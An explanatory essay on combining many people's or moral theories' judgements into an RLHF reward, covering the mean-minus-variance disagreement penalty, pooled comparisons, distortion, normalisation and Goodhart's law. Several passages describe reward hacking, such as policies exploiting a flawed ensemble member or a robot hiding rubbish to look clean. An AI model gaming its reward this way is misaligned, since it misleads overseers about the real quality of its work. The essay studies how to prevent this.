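# Rewarding AI with a Population's Combined Values, and Penalising Disagreement to Prevent Exploitation

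## What is the proposal, and what terms does it use?

An AI system that learns by reinforcement is trained with a reward, a number that measures how good each of its results was. During training, its behaviour shifts towards whatever increases the reward. If the system will serve many people, or if its designers are unsure which moral outlook is right, they can base the reward on many judgements. One proposal starts from a collection of value systems, which are consistent ways of scoring outcomes and may each belong to a person, a group or a moral theory. Each value system scores every possible action. An action's reward is the average of its scores, minus a penalty that grows as those scores move apart.

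In its simplest form the proposal fits on one line:

reward = m − λv

Suppose that n scorers give an outcome the scores s₁ to sₙ. A scorer can be a person, a model of a person or group, a moral theory, or a model trained on human judgements. Then m is the mean of the scores and v is their variance, the average squared distance from m. The designer chooses λ, a number of zero or more that sets how much to subtract from the average score for each unit of variance. If λ = 0, only the average counts.

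Suppose five scorers rate two actions. All five give the first action a 6, while four give the second a 10 and the fifth gives it a 0. The second action has the higher mean, 8 against 6, but its variance is 16 and the first action's is zero. The second action wins if λ is below 0.125 and loses if λ is above that. One dissenter in five can therefore overturn the choice that the plain average would give, and how easily this happens depends on λ, which somebody has to choose.

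In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) applied this formula to the training of language models, under the name "uncertainty-weighted optimization". They took it from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Their scorers were five near-identical models, all trained to predict the same human judgements, rather than people or moral theories.

### From comparisons to a reward

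The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes its steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text, and teach it to follow instructions by fine-tuning it on prompts with good answers that people have written. But good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the rest of the method relies on comparisons.

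Annotators compare two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer. The label records only which answer won, not the annotator's reasons.

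Next the developers fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

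P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices annotators made as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. This is harmless with one reward model, but with several, the variance across their scores partly measures differences in their zero points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made their reward models comparable by shifting each one's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero. Computing m − λv requires a convention like this.

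The last step trains the language model itself. In this role researchers call it a policy, written π: a rule that assigns, for each prompt x, a probability to every possible answer y. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. In the second, π_ref is a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first step, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over π's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under π_ref. The coefficient β sets how strongly moving away is penalised. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), approaches the maximum in many small steps. Liu and colleagues explain that without the KL penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference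 model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better.

The best policy under this objective has a known form, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses as its starting point. The policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At β = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times more likely relative to the others. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A point that the reward model awards by mistake has the same effect as a point the answer deserves.

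Best-of-K selection is a simpler way to optimise and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates K candidate answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger K means stronger optimisation. The resulting KL distance is log K − (K − 1)/K, so researchers can plot best-of-K on the same axis as reinforcement learning, although Gao and colleagues warn that this distance grows at very different rates under the two methods. Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 candidates, a distance of about 8.4, and Gao and colleagues searched up to 60,000, a distance of about 10.

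In both methods the reward model is a proxy, a measurable objective that the optimiser pursues in place of the true goal. Past some point, optimising the proxy further no longer helps the true goal and may damage it. This is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The disagreement penalty is one attempt to prevent overoptimisation.

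### Two things that disagreement can mean

Coste and colleagues used an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained for the same task and used together. They trained five models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The labels came from a single larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement, so every answer had a correct score, which each of the five models estimated. Where two of them differed, at least one was wrong. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty epistemic. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes it as a lack of knowledge in the model. More data about the answers on which the models differ should reduce it.

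People can disagree without anyone being wrong. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. This helps the majority a little and greatly harms the students who depend on the grant. More feedback would not solve the problem, because if four customers in five are well off, another million comparisons would only measure that proportion more precisely. The paper calls facts like a customer's income "hidden context", since they affect the feedback but are not given to the reward model. It also proves that ordinary reward-model training settles such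 differences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others in pairwise comparisons.

It is hard to tell from the labels alone whether annotators disagree because of random error or because they value different things, since either could produce a 75 to 25 split. Coste and colleagues cite figures showing that human annotators typically agree on 60 to 75% of comparisons. To imitate this, they flipped a quarter of their labels at random, and so treated the disagreement as noise around one right answer. The Bradley–Terry model is commonly interpreted in a similar way. In this interpretation, which *RewardUQ* adopts, each answer has one fixed reward and all the randomness is in the choice, so two annotators who choose differently are like two tosses of the same weighted coin. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for this kind of random error, but in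 their framework each annotator may also have their own utility function (a private scale of how good each answer is).

A penalty is calculated the same way for both kinds of disagreement, and some researchers put both into one formula. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures the spread across five value estimates inside the learning system and, separately, the spread across three simulated annotators. A weighted sum of the two then discounts the score of each action. (This discount divides the mean, whereas m − λv subtracts from it, but both penalise spread.) Singha explicitly assumes that the possible error in the reward grows with both kinds of spread. This is plausible for the value estimates, but it holds for the annotators only if their disagreement is a sign that the reward is wrong. In the Pell Grant case, their disagreement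 is a sign that customers have different needs.

A spread can also come from a single model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models that output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. Its datasets contain several annotations for every comparison, and it trains on the proportion favouring each answer instead of the common alternative of keeping only the majority's choice. Such a model provides a v without an ensemble, but users can't tell from a large v alone whether the annotators were careless, confused or divided about what matters.

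What could justify the penalty depends on whether the scorers are estimating one goal or hold different values. If they are estimating one goal, the penalty can be justified as caution about a fact. The mean is an estimate, a wide spread is a sign that it is unreliable, and an optimiser searching for high scores will tend to find overestimates. Hahami and colleagues formalise this by deriving m − λv from a worst-case assumption about an uncertain reward. If the scorers hold different values, there may be no correct score for m to estimate. Subtracting λv then counts people's disagreement about an action as a reason against it, which requires a moral or political argument because caution about facts cannot justify it.

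Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of putting values into a machine from the normative problem of choosing them. He thinks that even great confidence in one moral theory would not settle the normative problem, since other people would still reject the theory. He proposes looking for principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept. A penalty on disagreement resembles this idea because it favours outcomes that few scorers rate very differently from the rest, but Gabriel writes about principles and fair procedures for choosing them, not about the variance of scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise an objection that applies to m, even before any penalty is subtracted. They reject the thesis that an AI system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction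 of their aggregate preferences, and complain that applied methods typically pool preferences across individuals while overlooking how contested human values are.

One version of the idea falls between the two cases. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner considers several models of the same person's values, as an ensemble would contain, but denies that there is a set of true values for them to estimate. Several accounts of what a person wants can fit everything known about that person equally well. These accounts mostly agree in familiar situations but disagree in strange ones. Steiner thinks the notion of the person's preferences is breaking down in those strange situations, which is a reason to avoid them. A reader replies beneath the essay that sometimes every option is strange, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies.

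### The hope behind the penalty

An average offers little protection against a single bad scorer. Coste and colleagues point out that if one member of an ensemble overestimates an answer, the policy can still exploit that member even when the others are accurate. Suppose four scorers give an answer a 2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it a 30. The mean is 7.6, which beats a sound answer that all five score at 6. But the variance is about 125, so even a small λ of 0.02 lowers the first answer's score to about 5.1, below the sound answer's 6. The penalty is meant to catch actions that exploit a flaw in one scorer, because the other scorers should rate those actions poorly and so create disagreement.

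The hope is the same for value systems. Singha mentions a cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness and hides the rubbish instead of disposing of it. This will get a high rating from a scorer that considers only the floor, but not from one that also considers the cupboards. With enough scorers with different values, a trick that satisfies all of them should be harder to find than a trick that satisfies one.

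The proposal depends largely on the scorers having different flaws. If all of them consider only the floor, v is zero and hiding the rubbish earns full marks. How often do scorers share such an error, and does an optimiser find shared errors more often as it searches harder? The variance also doesn't show whether the outlying score is high or low. Four scores of 2 and one of 10 have the same variance as four scores of 10 and one of 2, but the lone 10 may come from a flaw being exploited, while the lone 2 may come from the only person the action would hurt. Can the same λ be right for both cases? When the scorers are people with different values, someone must also decide whom to include and how to put their scores on a common scale. If people are divided over every available action, including doing nothing, what should the system do?

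## How are many people's values combined into one reward?

Ordinary reward-model training already combines people's values, whether or not developers intend it, because it pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single score to each answer. This produces the Borda count ranking described by Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which an answer's place depends only on how often it wins comparisons.

### What pooled comparisons measure

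The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry model fits its scores. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model's predicted chance of a beating c is σ(r(a) − r(c)). At the best fit, every answer a satisfies

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c)

where both sums run over the other answers c, and P is the proportion of annotators who actually chose a. If the left side were too small, raising r(a) would make the data more probable, and if it were too large, lowering r(a) would. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every rival, so the left side is largest for the answer with the highest score. That answer must therefore also have the most actual wins. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give any answer any score.

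Win rates don't measure how much each person cares. In the college-admissions example, suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the Pell Grant information and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 10 units. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so showing the information does more good than harm. But it wins only 20% of comparisons, and the fitted model scores it about 1.4 points below the alternative. The win rate and score would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 units each.

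This calculation assumes that people always choose the option they prefer. If they sometimes err, and err more often when little is at stake, their errors give some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula. The well-off users then choose the grant information 27% of the time, the low-income users choose it almost always, and its overall win rate rises to about 42%. It still loses because σ flattens out. A user who gains 10 units is already almost certain to choose it, so a gain of 1,000 would barely raise the probability.

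Besides letting majorities outvote minorities, the pooled model can fail to pick the option that a majority prefers, even when that option also has the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options. Option a gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0, b gives 90% a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and c gives everyone 2. Option a has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c), and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the pooled model ranks options by their average win rate, and b beats c in 90% of comparisons, which raises b's average to 65%, above a's 60%. The model therefore puts b first, though it would have put a first if c, the option with the lowest average utility, had been left out.

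The pooled ranking does match average utility, under mild conditions, when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as they might if the disagreement were just noise. In the grant example, the distributions are not the same, because opinions about the grant are far more spread out than opinions about most other content.

In general, no algorithm can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people choose a and half choose b. An algorithm given only these choices must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

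### Why people gain by misreporting

Borda count also rewards tactical voting. Suppose five annotators rank three answers. Three of them prefer a to b to c, and two prefer b to a to c. If all are honest, a wins eight comparisons and b wins seven. If the two who favour b rank a last, below the answer they actually think is worst, a's total falls to six and b comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators for a reward model have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

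Labellers can also gain by misreporting under other ways of combining people's rewards. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example for max-min training, which maximises the reward of whoever does worst. One labeller values two actions at 0.5 and 0.75, and a second values them at 0.5 and 0.375. With honest reports, the rule picks the first action, which gives both labellers 0.5. By misreporting, the first labeller can make the rule pick the second action, gaining 0.25 while the second labeller loses 0.125.

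Some rules do remove the incentive to lie. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Lying changes the outcome only if the liar is picked, and then the truth would have served them at least as well. The drawbacks are that the outcome depends on chance and that a compromise everyone ranks second never wins.

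### How much average utility is lost

Comparisons may not identify the best policy, but a method could still come close to it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) used a quantity from voting theory, called distortion, to measure how close. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is worst. A perfect method scores 1, while a score of 3 means that some population gets only a third of the average utility it could have had.

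In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))). The number b is the Bradley–Terry temperature. Despite the name, a higher b means that people choose their preferred answer more reliably. When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

even with unlimited users. For large b, this is roughly b/2. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and D about 2.34.

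The proof uses two blocs of users. A small bloc values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. A large bloc values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at a tiny positive amount. With the right bloc sizes, every comparison splits 50 to 50, so the special answer can't be identified from the data, even though its average utility is D times that of the others. The comparisons don't reflect this difference because the small bloc's strong preference falls where σ has flattened out, so it counts for less than it should.

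Gölz and colleagues compared standard RLHF with an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At most D²; at least about b when b is large | Can grow exponentially with b |
| Nash learning | D | D |

Without a limit on KL divergence, standard RLHF moves to the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most D², or about 5.5 at b = 4.6. The limit increases the distortion when the answers that people compared differ from those the model can produce. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve an answer c that the reference model almost never gives. The scores of two other answers, a and b, then depend almost entirely on how they fare against c, not against each other, so the reward model may rank them in the wrong order. If it does, training picks the worse of the two, because the KL limit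 keeps the policy away from c. If developers choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion can have no upper bound. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard RLHF does when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, so the exponential result applies to mismatched data and may not describe typical training.

Nash learning uses win rates instead of a single score per answer. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy within the KL limit. A player's payoff is how often its answers beat the other's, minus how often they lose. The goal is the equilibrium, a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. Without the KL limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each option a probability. An option that beats every other by a majority gets all the probability. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all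 by the same margin, each gets a third.

In the three-option example above, maximal lotteries would choose a, which has the highest average utility, whereas the pooled reward model chose b. The guarantee holds because the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility, and a policy with far lower average utility could not do that. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how the guarantee also holds for training with a KL penalty, as long as the benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model.

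But Nash learning would still hide the grant information, because with two options it follows the majority, and showing the information wins at most 42% of comparisons. A worst-case bound limits such losses without preventing them. The bound also concerns the average over the whole population, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not extend to subgroups, so low-income students could do much worse than it suggests. Training a separate policy for every combination of groups would restore the guarantee, but ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and few would have much data.

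### Putting scores on a common scale

Comparisons don't record how strong people's preferences are, so a designer might ask for numbers instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's utilities by least squares recovers the average exactly. But the utilities must share a unit. A person's preferences among outcomes, and among gambles over outcomes, determine that person's utilities except for the zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If one person's scores are all multiplied by 1,000, that person's preferences stay the same, but the average now reflects little besides those scores. The disagreement penalty is even more sensitive to this rescaling than the average is, because v squares the differences between scores.

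The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the preferences of society, or of whoever chooses on its behalf, do too. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not determine the weights. Rescaling one person's utilities rescales the matching weight, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units of each person's utility.

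The plain mean m has the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires, but m − λv does not. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 10 and which gets 0. Each person is indifferent between this gamble and getting 5 for sure. The penalty still favours giving both people 5, because equal scores have no variance, while either result of the toss has a variance of 25. A designer who uses the penalty must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions, most naturally the one about shared indifference.

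Normalisation is a way to choose units without knowing how strongly people feel. Range normalisation subtracts each value system's lowest score and divides by the gap between its highest and lowest, so its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Variance normalisation subtracts each value system's average score over the options and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Both methods prevent anyone from gaining influence by using bigger numbers.

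They also remove real differences in how much people stand to gain or lose. If the grant question is the only decision, range normalisation rescales both the low-income students' gain of 10 and the other students' loss of 1 to a size of 1. The majority wins again, by 0.8 to 0.2. When the normalisation covers many decisions, a student who cares more about the grant than about anything else regains some influence on that question but loses influence on the others.

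### Variance voting among moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalisation to an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory i has a credence C_i, the probability that the agent or its designer gives to that theory. It also has a score Q_i(a), the total value it expects if the agent takes action a now and follows its usual policy afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest total

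Σ C_i · (Q_i(a) − μ_i) / d_i

where μ_i is theory i's average score over the available actions and d_i is a standard deviation that measures how widely its scores vary across actions. Ecoffet and Lehman call this rule variance voting.

Variance voting is easy to confuse with the disagreement penalty because both use a variance. Variance voting uses the variance of one theory's scores across different actions, only to set that theory's scale. The v in m − λv is the variance of different scorers' scores for one action, and it lowers the reward. Suppose two equally credible theories give an action normalised scores of +2 and −2, and both give another action 0. Variance voting treats the two actions as equally good, but the disagreement penalty takes 4λ off the first action's reward.

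The experiments took place in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes and harms someone else. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counted only those whom the agent actively harmed. In one version the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track and a simplified normalisation over this one decision, the scores work out as follows:

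| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Normalised utilitarian | Normalised deontological | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, but in the experiments variance voting selected it as a compromise whenever the two credences were fairly similar. It did so more readily as the number of people on the main track grew.

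Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with Nash voting, which shares only its use of an equilibrium with Nash learning from human feedback. In Nash voting, a separate learning agent represents each theory and casts votes from a limited budget to influence the decision. In the basic trolley problem, each agent spent its whole budget on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. In the three-action version, Nash voting almost never chose the compromise. Both flaws were less severe when the agents were uncertain about later decisions or about which theory they were up against. Variance voting avoids these tactics because it computes each theory's votes directly from that theory's scores.

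It has its own flaw, which appeared when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event. Utilitarianism scored doomsday −300 and deontology scored it −10, and the agent never chose it. But adding it often made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley. Suppose, in a single decision, that ten people are on the main track, that diverting the trolley harms one, and that the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism. With only two actions, normalisation makes the two theories' preferences equally strong before they are weighted by credence, so the agent follows utilitarianism and diverts the trolley. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores from 4.5 to about 139, but that of the deontological scores only from 0.5 to about 4.5. Dividing by these larger deviations shrinks the utilitarian preference for saving nine people almost to nothing, so the agent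 lets the trolley run. Range normalisation fails in the same way, since doomsday also widens the ranges. A designer who chooses the list of options therefore also affects how much each theory counts.

These were toy problems with two theories and hand-written scores, but they show that normalisation can be built into reinforcement learning and can find compromises. They also show that its results depend on options nobody would take. As an alternative for future work, Ecoffet and Lehman mention asking people how an agent should act under moral uncertainty and inferring a common scale from their answers.

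Another approach is to give everyone the same scale from the start. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) define a value system partly by judgements between −1 and 1 of how far each action promotes or demotes each value. They then find the consensus judgement that is closest to everyone's, where a parameter p determines what "closest" means. Suppose four people judge an action at 1 and a fifth at −1. With p = 1, the consensus minimises the total distance, which gives 1, the majority's judgement. With p = 2, it is the mean, 0.6. As p goes to infinity, it minimises the largest distance from anyone's judgement, which gives 0. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first result utilitarian and the last egalitarian, and they applied the method to data from the European Values Study. The method makes the choice of rule explicit but assumes that one person's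 −1 means the same as another's.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a small portfolio of policies that approximately covers a wide range of aggregation rules, so that people can look at the trade-offs before they commit to a definition of social welfare.

### Keeping several reward functions

All of these methods produce one score or one ranking. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several reward functions, each with a weight. Together, the functions should be pairwise calibrated, meaning that if 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, functions with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. The error is the average squared gap between the two proportions. For the grant question, two functions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would match the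 population perfectly.

They prove that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough to keep the error to ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so in practice they add one reward model at a time, training each on the disagreement that the earlier ones failed to reproduce. They tested this on four datasets, three with human annotations and one with scores from models. Two to four reward models typically matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that always picks one answer could. A single model that predicts proportions, as a Bradley–Terry model does, would be a harder baseline to beat.

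The reward functions in a calibrated set may not match the views of any real group or person, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same pairwise proportions. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, functions that disagree with the population unusually often, while keeping the set roughly calibrated. They aim to exclude extreme views, but in the grant example taken alone, a strict enough threshold would remove the low-income students' function, because it disagrees with a random user 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the majority's function.

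Halpern and colleagues train one policy for each reward function in the set and suggest three ways developers could use them. The system can show the user several answers or merge them into one, pick the policy that fits the user's declared preferences, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. With random choice, a fifth of conversations would mention the Pell Grant, whether or not the student needed it. Matching policies to users would work better here if students say what they need. These approaches suit advice and creative writing, where different users can get different answers, but are less useful when one decision applies to everybody.

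### Whose judgements go in

Every method so far starts with a fixed set of annotators, but the choice of annotators changes the result. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. On a five-point scale, their ratings differed on 85% of the items. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently, but the way the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. Agreement was also low within each group, so demographic groups are poor proxies for value systems.

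Majority votes can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so a method that kept only the winner would have discarded an answer most of the judges accepted. In one of the paper's examples, the date of Malaysia's independence can be 1957 or 1963, depending on whether the question concerns the Federation of Malaya or the later formation of Malaysia. The sample is small, but the result suggests that forcing people to choose one answer creates some of the conflict that aggregation then has to resolve.

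One broader sample is PRISM, the dataset behind the South African president example, which drew on 1,500 people from 75 countries. Reward models in use may still favour some groups over others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and converted their scores into distributions of answers. How closely these matched the public's answers varied mainly from model to model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

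Annotators' answers also may not express values at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A disagreement penalty computed from such data would partly penalise the AI's answers for being hard to judge. People who were never asked don't affect m or v, so an action that harms only them can have a high mean and no disagreement.

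## Why does optimising an imperfect reward go wrong?

Any reward that combines people's judgements will score some outcomes too high or too low. It may still rank most ordinary answers sensibly. But an optimiser searches for the highest score, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward overrates it. The harder the optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find overrated answers.

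Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can make a proxy fail under optimisation, and note that they often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the goal, such as luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates may not be the best players.

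Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy was reliable. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so the usual relationship between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds in a severe storm.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering the records, without teaching the students anything.

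In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals respond to the measure. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

A simple example shows the regressional case. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution, so the proxy score is quality plus error. If the system generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, that answer's expected score is about 3.55, but its expected true quality is only about 1.77, and the rest is error. The errors average zero over all answers, but answers with positive errors are more likely to be selected.

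The search is still worth doing. A random answer has an expected quality of 0, and a search using a perfect reward model would find one of about 2.51, so the noisy model gives 71% of the possible gain. However, its score of 3.55 overstates the quality of the chosen answer.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this kind of disappointment in *The optimizer's curse*. Suppose a firm estimates the value of three projects that are all really worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so a firm that picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Economists already knew of a similar effect in competitive bidding, but Smith and Winkler point out that it can affect any attempt to optimise using imperfect estimates.

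Their remedy is Bayesian: move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and move it further if the estimate is less reliable. For normally distributed quality and an independent normal error with mean zero, the adjustment is

expected quality = μ + (proxy score − μ) · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where μ is the average quality. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the example μ is 0 and the two variances are equal, so the formula halves every score, and 3.55 becomes 1.77.

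If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage corrects the expected quality of each answer but keeps the answers in the same order, so the same one is chosen. When reliability varies, the choice can change. Suppose, with true quality distributed as before, that one answer scores 3 with an error variance of 1 and another scores 4 with an error variance of 3. After shrinkage their expected qualities are 1.5 and 1, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice. A disagreement penalty also lowers unreliable high scores, but subtracting λv lowers unreliable low scores too, whereas shrinkage raises them towards the average.

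*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to overcome, because one can "just use Bayes". But using Bayes this way requires knowing how the reward's errors are distributed, including the very large errors that an intensive search is most likely to find.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. A normal distribution has a light tail, so very large errors are too rare to matter much. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

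Suppose a different reward model scores 999 answers in every 1,000 perfectly. The remaining answer gets a large bonus unrelated to its quality, and the bonuses vary so much in size that they swamp all differences in quality. The expected true quality of the winning answer is then as follows:

| Candidates searched (K) | Normal error on every answer | Rare, very large error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
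| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With up to 100 candidates, the reward model with rare errors gives better results, and a developer who checked 100 of its scores would probably find nothing wrong. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a bonus, and the search then picks the answer with the largest bonus, however bad it is. With 10,000, the search does no better than picking an answer at random.

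El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more general results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an independent error, keep only the options with the highest proxy scores, and work out how the goal changes as they keep fewer options. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving, although its correlation with the proxy among the remaining options slowly falls to zero. If the goal is limited to values between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the goal levels off.

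With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, and a goal between 0 and 1, the average goal first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to where it would have been with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case in which this happens even though the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the goal's. The average falls because the larger a power-law error has to be to pass a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score, so if it gets there, it usually ends up further above the threshold. Among the top scorers, worse options therefore tend to score higher.

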